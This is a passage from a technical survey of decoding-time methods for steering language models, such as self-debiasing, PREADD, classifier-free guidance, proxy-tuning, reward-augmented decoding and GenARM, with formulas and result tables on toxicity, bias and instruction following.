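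A negative $\Delta$ means that the invitation made the token more likely. The program multiplies the probability of each such token by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$, where $\lambda$ is the control strength, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor never goes below 0.01, because a token with zero probability in the test text would make perplexity infinite.

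If the invitation raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, $\Delta$ is −0.2, and with $\lambda = 10$ the token keeps about 14% of its weight. If it raises a rare token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, $\Delta$ is only −0.009 and the token keeps 91%, even though the invitation made it ten times as likely. Self-debiasing therefore acts mainly on common continuations. That suited the main experiment, which used beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable continuation and so rarely picks unlikely words. With random sampling, rare abusive words would probably appear in the output more often.

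Schick and colleagues give two reasons for not simply telling the model that the text is *not* racist. Language models of the time handled negation badly, and the statement itself changes the subject. Somebody who reads "The following text is not racist" expects a sentence related to racism, so "the sun is shining" becomes an unlikely continuation. Self-debiasing avoids this side effect because any two tokens that the invitation didn't make likelier keep their relative probabilities.

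To avoid several attributes at once, the program runs the model with a separate prompt inviting each attribute and uses the lowest $\Delta$. Each added attribute requires another pass through the model, but users can choose which attributes to avoid. A crime writer, for example, could leave violence off the list.

### Toxicity and perplexity on GPT-2 XL

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to write abuse. They generated one continuation per prompt, so the percentages below are much lower than a worst-of-25 score would be. They debiased for all six attributes together:

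| Method | Toxic continuations | Average over six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no control | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not measured |
| DAPT on 10,000 inoffensive documents | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

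Perplexity here measures how well the controlled model predicts Wikipedia articles. The DExperts tests measured how well another model predicted the generated text, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The rise to 21.4 means that self-debiasing also penalizes some harmless words in ordinary prose, which is why Schick and colleagues call it "often overly aggressive".

The damage did not show in the generated text. Three annotators judged each continuation of 100 prompts, and with $\lambda = 100$ the share they found toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7%. They also rated the controlled text slightly more fluent than the original, at 87.0% against 83.3%. By Perspective's scores, more of the same texts were toxic, but the relative drop was similar, from 69% to 31%.

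Self-debiasing has little effect when the preceding text already determines what comes next. Given a prompt that quotes a police report up to the beginning of a threat, GPT-2 XL produced the same repeated death threat with and without self-debiasing at $\lambda = 10$. This is probably because the model gave each word a probability near 1 under both prompts, so the two probabilities barely differed.

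Self-debiasing's advantage over DAPT in the table also depends on the data used for DAPT. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), which also used the hard prompts, further pretraining on the least toxic 2% or 5% of a corpus reduced toxicity more than self-debiasing did. Schick and colleagues had filtered their documents less strictly, keeping any with less than a 25% probability of showing an unwanted attribute. The choice of $\lambda$ could also change which method ranked higher, and combining the two worked better than DAPT alone.

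There are no toxicity results for other sizes of GPT-2. The closest evidence comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. Self-debiasing lowered the preference from 60.5% to 56.8% for BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and from 59.7% to 56.4% for BERT-large, with 336 million. The preference fell most for RoBERTa-large, from 65.5% to 58.8%. RoBERTa-large is about the size of BERT-large but was also trained on web text, and Schick and colleagues suspect that training on more biased text helped it recognize bias. If so, removing such text from pretraining would weaken this kind of control.

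### PREADD: one multiplier for both directions

Self-debiasing can only push text away from an attribute. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, compared logarithms of probabilities instead, which lets one formula work in both directions. For a text $x$ and a prefix $r$ that describes the attribute, the difference is

$$d = \log P(x_t \mid r, x_{<t}) - \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and PREADD adds a multiple of it to the log probability without the prefix:

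$$\log \tilde P(x_t) = \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \alpha d + \text{constant}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the prefix has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the result is ordinary prompting. Setting $\alpha = 2$ doubles the prefix's effect on every token's log probability, and $\alpha = -1$ reverses it. Ordinary prompting has no adjustable strength, so a user whose prompt is too weak can only reword it.

An invented example with three tokens shows how the two methods treat the same numbers. Here the prefix invites toxic text and makes token C likelier:

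| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With the prefix | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| PREADD, α = −1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Self-debiasing lowers C and keeps A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 3. PREADD also raises A's weight because the prefix makes A less likely, so the ratio of A to B grows from about 1.7 to 2.8. When the prefix makes a rare token ten times as likely, PREADD cuts the token's weight by 90%, while self-debiasing cuts it by only 9%.

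Pei and colleagues tested PREADD on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta with no instruction tuning. One baseline was a prefix stating that the text does not have the attribute. The other was FUDGE, a trained method in which a classifier reweights each candidate token. Yang and Klein had developed FUDGE themselves, so they had the experience to run it properly. For toxicity, its classifier was a 125-million-parameter OPT trained on the toxicity labels of RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the average Perspective score of the continuations, instead of the share above a threshold:

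| Method | 1,000 random prompts | 1,000 most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, no control | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Prefix stating that the text is not toxic | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, fixed prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, prefix chosen for each prompt | 0.122 | 0.326 |

Stating that the text was not toxic made it more toxic, as Schick and colleagues' argument about negation would suggest. PREADD with the fixed prefix lowered toxicity by 20% on the toxic prompts and by 12% on the random ones. It clearly beat FUDGE on the toxic prompts, but the differences on the random ones were not statistically significant. The method in the last row isn't zero-shot control as defined here, because its prefixes come from the 1,000 sentences outside the test set with the highest toxicity scores.

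Annotators confirmed the improvement on the toxic prompts, judging 43.8% of the continuations toxic with the fixed prefix, compared with 56.0% for OPT alone. Differences in fluency and relevance were not significant.

In the sentiment test, the model had to continue the opening of a film review with the opposite sentiment. With $\alpha = 2$, PREADD succeeded on 63.1% of positive openings and 62.4% of negative ones. FUDGE reached 53.2% and 55.1%, the plain prompt 30.7% and 36.5%, and OPT alone 16.8% and 14.1%. PREADD's perplexity rose from about 50 to 68. FUDGE's was only about 24, but it sampled from the 100 most probable tokens, while the other methods sampled from the whole vocabulary. This restriction lowers perplexity by itself, so the perplexity figures don't show which method produces better text.

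PREADD reduced gender bias on average, but mostly by making female pronouns more likely in general. Pei and colleagues cut off sentences about 40 occupations just before a pronoun and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5. The prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", with $\alpha = -1$, lowered the average distance from 0.201 to 0.157. FUDGE, with only 792 training examples, left it at 0.201. PREADD made female pronouns more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations. This reduced the average bias because OPT favored male pronouns for thirty of them. For mechanic, for example, the probability of a female pronoun rose from 0.28 to 0.51. But OPT already favored female pronouns for the other ten, and PREADD increased the imbalance for eight of these, including hairdresser, where the probability rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

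These tests don't show that prompts can replace the best trained guides. Pei and colleagues did not compare PREADD with GeDi, DExperts or Quark. The DExperts test used the worst of 25 continuations and the PREADD test used averages, so their results aren't directly comparable. On ordinary prompts, even FUDGE's small classifier matched PREADD when PREADD used a fixed prefix.

### Classifier-free guidance

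The same formula came to language models by a second route, from image generation. Early image generators used a separate classifier to push a picture towards a caption $c$, multiplying the probability of a picture $x$ by $P(c \mid x)^\gamma$. Classifier-free guidance removes the classifier by applying Bayes' rule to the generator itself, since $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$. An image model needs special training to generate both with and without a caption. A language model doesn't, as Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, because one can simply leave out the prompt. For a prompt $c$ and the text $w$ generated so far, they sample from

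$$\log \hat P(w_i \mid c) = \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) + \gamma\big(\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}, c) - \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\big) + \text{constant}$$

Classifier-free guidance with $\gamma = 1$ is ordinary prompting, and larger values give the prompt more weight. After a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris, guidance raised the probability of words about dragons and cathedrals and lowered the probability of "Queensland" and "1913".

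A user can also replace the version without a prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what to move away from. Sanchez and colleagues used this to make GPT4All-J, an open chatbot, follow instructions about style. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's question. The positive prompt was the same text with a change such as "write a sad response", so the difference between the two was almost entirely the sadness.

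In a blind comparison at $\gamma = 3$, people judged that the guided answer followed the style instruction better in 75% of cases and was about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one (52%). Relevance declined from $\gamma = 4$. The study collected 611 votes over six values of $\gamma$, so each percentage is based on roughly a hundred votes.

Most of the paper's other tests measure accuracy, not control of an attribute. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, guidance with $\gamma = 1.5$ raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Small from 32.6% to 44.6% and that of LLaMA-65B from 79.1% to 84.0%. But all four LLaMA models got worse on two sets of factual questions, BoolQ and TriviaQA, and every model tested got worse on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun or blank refers to. Guidance also makes output less varied. A 350-million-parameter code model solved slightly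 more problems on the first attempt with $\gamma = 1.1$, but given 100 attempts it solved 20.1%, compared with 22.0% without guidance.

Each token needs two passes through the model, which almost doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues therefore compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, while the guided models did better on two and worse on two. They conclude that guidance is generally as good as doubling the model's size, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing equality. In practice, guidance saves memory, because both passes use the same weights.

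### How the three methods relate to DExperts

DExperts draws tokens from $z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)$. PREADD and classifier-free guidance put different logits from a single model into the same expression:

| Method | $z$ | $z^+$ | $z^-$ | Usual strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | 2 to 3.2 |
| PREADD | Text alone | Text with prefix | Text alone | −1 or 2 |
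| Classifier-free guidance | Text without prompt, or with negative prompt | Text with prompt | Same as $z$ | 1.5 to 3 |

When the negative prompt is empty, PREADD and classifier-free guidance are the same formula with $\alpha = \gamma$. The strengths are not on the same scale as those of DExperts, because there the contrast is added to a model that is already running normally. Rewriting guidance in that form gives

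$$z^- + \gamma(z^+ - z^-) = z^+ + (\gamma - 1)(z^+ - z^-)$$

so $\gamma = 3$ corresponds to a DExperts strength of 2 applied to the prompted model.

With $\alpha = -1$, PREADD becomes $2z - z^+$, which is DExperts with an anti-expert, no expert and a strength of 1. Liu and colleagues ran that version of DExperts at a strength of 2 and found that it made text repetitive. PREADD has an advantage here because it uses the base model itself as the "anti-expert". If the prefix doesn't affect a token, the two logits are equal and the contrast doesn't change the token's logit, which isn't guaranteed with an anti-expert trained on other text.

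Self-debiasing fits the pattern only loosely. In logarithms, and ignoring the lower limit on its factor, it is

$$\log \tilde p(w) = \log p(w \mid x) + \lambda \min\big(0,\; p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{invitation}, x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Self-debiasing subtracts probabilities, while the other methods subtract logits, and it discards every positive difference. A token's probability can therefore rise only through rescaling, which avoids the runaway tokens that led Liu and colleagues to restrict sampling to the base model's nucleus before applying their method. PREADD does have this problem. Its text becomes incoherent above a strength of about 2.5 in either direction, and Pei and colleagues also recommend truncating to the base model's nucleus first.

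### Versions for instruction-tuned models

Later researchers moved the contrast into the system prompts of chatbots. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) adds a "reverse" system prompt that encourages unsafe answers and subtracts a multiple of the resulting logits from those under the normal prompt. As in earlier methods, the added prompt encourages the unwanted behavior, but instruction tuning has made the model more responsive to it.

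Hand-written prompts may not bring out the full difference. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) therefore trains two soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts one to elicit refusals and the other to elicit harmful answers. It takes a few minutes on one A100 graphics card and uses a small set of generated examples. The method is not zero-shot, but it needs far less training than a DExperts pair.

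*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) combines classifier-free guidance and a negative prompt with a cutoff that excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the normal prompt, much like the cutoff in DExperts. The paper acknowledges that this breaks the link with Bayes' rule but reports that it works well in practice.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that classifier-free guidance is common in image generation but not widely used when large language models generate text. It proposes moving the contrast into reinforcement learning after pretraining, so that generation doesn't need a second pass through the model.

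### Control through attention

One can also strengthen part of a model's input without comparing two distributions. Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür (2021), in *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did this at Amazon with what they call control knobs. Their model was BART-base, fine-tuned for conversation. BART has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the reply. For every new token, a mechanism called cross-attention gives each input token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The main knob multiplies these weights by numbers $\mathbf b$ chosen by hand and rescales them:

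$$\text{new weights} = \frac{\mathbf b \odot \text{old weights}}{\text{sum of } (\mathbf b \odot \text{old weights})}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each weight by its own number. Suppose the input has three tokens from a fact sheet and four from the conversation, all with equal weight. Multiplying the fact tokens' weights by 5 raises their share of the total weight from 43% to 79%.

With this setting, human ratings of how informative the replies were rose from 3.43 to 3.84 out of 5, while ratings of fluency and relevance did not change significantly. Some of the gain came from copying the fact sheet. In a chat about prime ministers, for example, the reply repeated most of the sheet's definition of "politician". A second control blends the decoder with one that has learned to reproduce its input. A third adds an averaged encoding of sample sentences. For example, adding the encoding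 of sample questions is meant to make the model ask more questions.

In Amazon Science's *Controlling language generation models without training data*, Namazifar reports that changing the weights of self-attention, which the decoder uses to draw on its own earlier output, produced gibberish. This failure matters because GPT-style models have no separate cross-attention and process both prompt and output through the same self-attention.

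Later methods avoid this by favoring only the instruction, and *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three of them. PASTA reduces the weight of everything except the instruction in selected attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. SpotLight adjusts all heads so that the instruction always gets at least a set share, and INSTABOOST adds a fixed boost in all heads. None of them needs a second pass, but *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) explains that such methods often slow generation down, and that editing the full table of attention weights is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used faster way of computing attention.

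### Why the model's own ability sets the limit

A prompt can only bring out a distinction that the model already makes, whereas an expert and an anti-expert can use labelled text to learn an attribute that the base model doesn't recognize. If a model gives the same probabilities with and without the invitation, the difference is zero, and multiplying it by 100 has no effect. If the model responds to the wrong feature of the prompt, a higher strength amplifies the mistake, as the shift towards "she" in PREADD shows.

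The self-diagnosis tests are the clearest evidence that small models are poor at this. GPT-2 Small failed on all six attributes, and smaller models did no better than chance when the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it, while larger ones did reasonably well. However, recognizing an attribute in a finished text differs from avoiding it while writing, and the two sizes of BERT benefited about equally from self-debiasing. Classifier-free guidance also helped GPT-2 Small on LAMBADA, but there the prompt is the passage itself, so the model doesn't need to understand a described attribute.

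The wording of the description also affects how well the method works. Schick and colleagues replaced their full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "sexist". With the keywords at $\lambda = 100$, an average of 22.3% of continuations still had an unwanted attribute, more than with the full descriptions at $\lambda = 50$. A user can write a description of a new attribute in a minute but may need to try many wordings, and without labelled examples has no easy way to measure which one works.

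Larger models should interpret the descriptions better, but contrasting their outputs also requires more computation. DExperts could steer GPT-2 Large with guide models a sixth of its size. In prompt contrast, the second distribution has to come from the base model, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs a second full pass for every token.

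## Proxy-tuning and reward-guided decoding: small trained guides on large models

Unlike a second prompt, a small trained guide doesn't need another full pass through the base model, so it adds relatively less compute as base models grow. From 2023 on, several groups used small guides to steer open models with up to 180 billion parameters. Some went beyond controlling a single attribute and tried to transfer everything a small model learns when developers turn it into a chatbot.

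### Proxy-tuning

In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small model after fine-tuning, and the anti-expert is the same model before it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, otherwise kept the DExperts formula, with a control strength of 1 in the main experiments:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

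Each $s$ stands for one model's logits. The difference between the two small models' logits is the change fine-tuning made to each token's score, and the formula adds that change to the large model's scores. Nobody has to train an anti-expert, and the expert may already be publicly available.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The large untuned model has the right answer but would rather continue with another question. The small tuned model answers, but wrongly:

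| Logits | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, untuned | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Small, tuned | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Small, untuned | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tuned minus untuned | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Proxy-tuned | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning raised both cities equally, so the large model's preference for Canberra decides between them. Softmax gives Canberra a probability of 0.87.

Liu, Han and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2, which comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Each size has an untuned version and a chat version trained on instructions and human feedback. The two 7B versions served as guides for the larger untuned models:

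| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, % preferred to an older OpenAI model's answers | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, % correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Hateful prompts, % toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, % correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
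| Misleading questions, free answers, % true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the chat model, and 91% at 13B. But by the table's figures, it closed about 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions and only 53% on arithmetic and 65% on the multiple-choice questions.

The measure also makes a high score easy to reach, because untuned models barely answer questions. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap. With the 7B chat model as the baseline instead, proxy-tuning closes about 70% of the remaining gap on open-ended instructions, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple choice. It improved on the small model wherever there was room to improve, but fell well short of direct tuning on the harder tests.

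Open-ended answers to misleading questions are the exception. The proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and was almost as informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which proxy-tuning leaves intact. On the 13B model, truthfulness kept rising as they increased the control strength to 2, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions.

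Proxy-tuning did worst on programming. With a 7B code model as the expert, the 13B model solved 65.7% of one set of Python problems within ten attempts, fewer than the 68.9% the expert solved alone. The 70B model reached 70.7%, compared with 89.2% after direct tuning. Regrouping the formula shows what went wrong:

$$s_{\text{small, tuned}} + (s_{\text{large}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

Anything the combination adds to the expert must come from the difference between the large and small untuned models. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once the expert has specialized in code. It helped much more on trivia, where the 70B model guided by a trivia-trained expert answered 62.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for the expert alone and nearly matching the 63.1% from direct tuning. The larger model has presumably stored more facts, and the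 expert only has to supply the form of the answer.

An analysis of single tokens supports this division of labor. In arithmetic answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 for tokens to the right, where it fills in the result. On the misleading questions, it mostly promoted phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

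Generation with proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B, mostly because the program ran the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as the tuned model but occupied three graphics cards instead of one. Proxy-tuning saves computation in training. Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned their own 7B experts on four A100 cards but needed 256 TPU chips to tune the 70B model for comparison.

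### Emulated fine-tuning: the formula derived from a reward

A few months earlier, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had arrived at the same formula from reinforcement learning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest reward $r$ for its responses without moving too far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

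$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a complete response and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. One can check the solution by solving it for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other model does better.

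The argument also works in reverse. Given any fine-tuned model and its original, the reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

makes the fine-tuned model the best solution, whatever method its developers actually used. Suppose a small model gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. The odds of the second response have risen by a factor of about 7.4, which with $\beta = 1$ means that its reward is higher by 2. A larger model that gave the two responses equal probability would, with the same reward, end up at 0.12 and 0.88. In general,

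$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

and taking logarithms gives the proxy-tuning formula. The derivation explains why a strength of 1 is a natural choice, since it applies exactly the reward implied by the small pair.

The result is exact only for complete responses. There are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step. This ignores how a token affects the rewards available later in the response. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that a small model learns the same reward a large model would, so this has to be tested experimentally.

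The experiments separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by combining models of different sizes from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. A large untuned model guided by a small pair gained nearly 70% of the difference in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models, but its gains in helpfulness were smaller. A small untuned model guided by a large pair improved more in helpfulness than in accuracy. As in proxy-tuning's trivia and arithmetic results, the guides transfer a way of responding, while most of the factual knowledge comes from the large model.

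GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of accuracy, but crowdworkers may be worse. GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed on whether a response contained any factual error for only 61% of 100 responses. Mitchell and colleagues then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77%.

Because each reward is a difference of log probabilities, users can also mix rewards during generation. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then weighted their rewards by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ smoothly shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. The mixed reward gave better combinations of the two when applied to a 70B model than to a 7B model.

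Speculative decoding recovers much of this lost speed without changing the output. The small chat model usually chooses the same token as the full combination, so it can write several tokens ahead. The other two models then check the block in a single pass each, and generation resumes from the first disagreement. On questions from a Reddit forum, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for an ordinary 70B chat model, though that model could also use speculative decoding.

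### Reward-augmented decoding: one score per candidate

A guide can also be a scorer that reads a text and returns a number. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the output layer of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, so that it gave one reward between 0 and 1 instead of a logit for every token. At each step, their method (RAD) takes the base model's $k$ most probable tokens, appends each to the text in turn and scores the results. If $\mathbf z_t$ holds the candidates' logits and $\boldsymbol\rho_t$ their rewards, the new probabilities are

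$$\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf z_t + \beta\,\boldsymbol\rho_t)$$

With $\beta = 100$, raising a token's reward by 0.01 multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.7. Unlike GeDi, which learns from two classes, the reward model can learn from graded labels, such as the share of annotators who found a comment toxic.

GeDi was designed to avoid the computation needed to score every candidate separately. RAD does score them separately, but it limits the computation by considering only 20 or 50 candidates and using a reward model that reads in one direction. In this kind of model, a token's internal vectors don't depend on later tokens, so they stay valid as the text grows. The program stores them and processes only the newly added token for each candidate. With 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, it processes 400 tokens, rather than the 4,200 needed to reread the generated text every time.

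The scorer must also judge unfinished sentences. Deng and Raffel therefore trained it to predict the final label $\hat r$ from every prefix of a text of $l$ tokens:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. The factor $t$ gives longer prefixes more weight, since the label is usually hard to predict from the first few words.

On GPT-2 Large with the usual 10,000 non-toxic prompts, RAD lowered toxicity probability further than GeDi or DExperts:

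| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.257 | 0.384 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.055 | 0.242 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.021 | 0.201 | 0.84 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 0.026 | 0.211 | 0.84 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.83 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.78 |

Deng and Raffel rescored all these texts with Perspective in 2023, so the comparison within the table is fair. They also report that RAD matches Quark, but they copied Quark's scores from 2022. Rescoring lowered plain GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.257, and would probably have lowered Quark's too. The perplexity comparison with DExperts is similarly flawed, because it mixes figures from teams that measured perplexity differently.

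In the sentiment test, RAD's strongest setting produced positive continuations of negative prompts 63.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Quark and 36.4% for DExperts. RAD may have had an advantage because one of the two datasets used to train its reward model was also used to train the classifier that graded the results.

The same small reward model steered Meta's first LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. With $\beta = 100$, the toxicity probability of LLaMA 65B fell from 0.215 to 0.081 and its perplexity rose from 10.4 to 12.3. Raising $\beta$ to 500 cut the toxicity probability to 0.019 but raised perplexity to 28.6. The size of the base model made little difference, but control was clearly weaker than on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA's vocabulary splits text differently from GPT-2's, so the reward model has to score fragments that rarely occurred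 in its training.

The RAD paper estimates that its method increases the computation per token 3.4 times on GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times on LLaMA 65B. These figures count arithmetic operations, not time, and they leave out the storing and copying of vectors for every candidate. In proxy-tuning, two 7B guides add about 20% to the arithmetic of a 70B model, but they made generation about 50% slower.

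### GenARM: a reward for every token in one pass

RAD needs a separate score for each candidate. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed that step by using a language model as the reward model. Its log probability for each token counts as that token's reward, and the rewards add up over the response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A single pass gives the rewards of all possible next tokens, as in GeDi. GenARM combines them with the base model's probabilities according to the formula from reward maximization:

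$$\tilde P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability and $\beta_r$ is a scale. This pushes the total reward of the preferred response above that of the rejected one. In a pair about dealing with disagreement, the trained model gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel", although the labels covered only whole responses. GenARM uses no anti-expert. The pairs probably do part of its work, because a feature that both responses share gives training little reason to reward it.

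One might worry that forcing rewards to be log probabilities restricts what the guide can express. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Any reward $r$ can be replaced by

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y')}$$

which is the log probability of a response and differs from $r$ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. Such a shift changes neither which response wins nor the best model under the KL penalty. The proof concerns complete responses, however, and sampling token by token remains an approximation, as in emulated fine-tuning.

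In the first test, a 7B guide steered a 7B LLaMA model on 300 prompts. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers in 48% of cases and those of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model itself on preference pairs, in 45%. GenARM also did much better than ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished responses. The two ran at similar speeds, with GenARM taking 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS 7.7. Transfer-Q, which generates a continuation of each candidate before scoring it, took 131 seconds and still lost to GenARM.

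The more relevant test for large models used Tulu 2, a family of open models based on Llama 2. A 7B guide steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 805 prompts. It beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B it closed more than 70% of the gap to DPO when the judge compared answers with the smallest Tulu model's, but only about 50 to 60% when the judge compared them with GPT-4's. These figures are lower than the 88% for proxy-tuning, but the starting point was harder because the unguided Tulu models had already learned to follow instructions.

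In the comparison with GPT-4, a much simpler method, best-of-16 sampling, beat both GenARM and the DPO-trained 70B model after a correction for length. In this method, the model writes 16 complete responses and a reward model picks one. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues attribute the result to its short responses, whose scores the correction raises when GPT-4's answers are long. GenARM won when the judge compared it directly with best-of-16, and it writes only one response instead of 16.

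A user can combine several guides, each with its own weight. In one example, the prompt asked how to post tweets that look as if they came from the president. A model tuned only for helpfulness gave instructions, and one tuned only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with a guide for each goal, warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account. Two 7B guides also steered a 65B model in this way.

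Each additional preference requires training and running another guide. *PARM* (2025) instead uses one reward model with a separate set of parameters for each preference. *UniARM* (2026) describes this method as mixing the parameters in proportions the user chooses.

### Why different vocabularies cannot be added

Proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning and GenARM all combine the models' scores token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. Different tokenizers may split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" or into "unh" and "appy", and they may number their tokens differently. If entry 500 is "un" in one vocabulary and a comma in another, adding the logits by entry number would produce nonsense.

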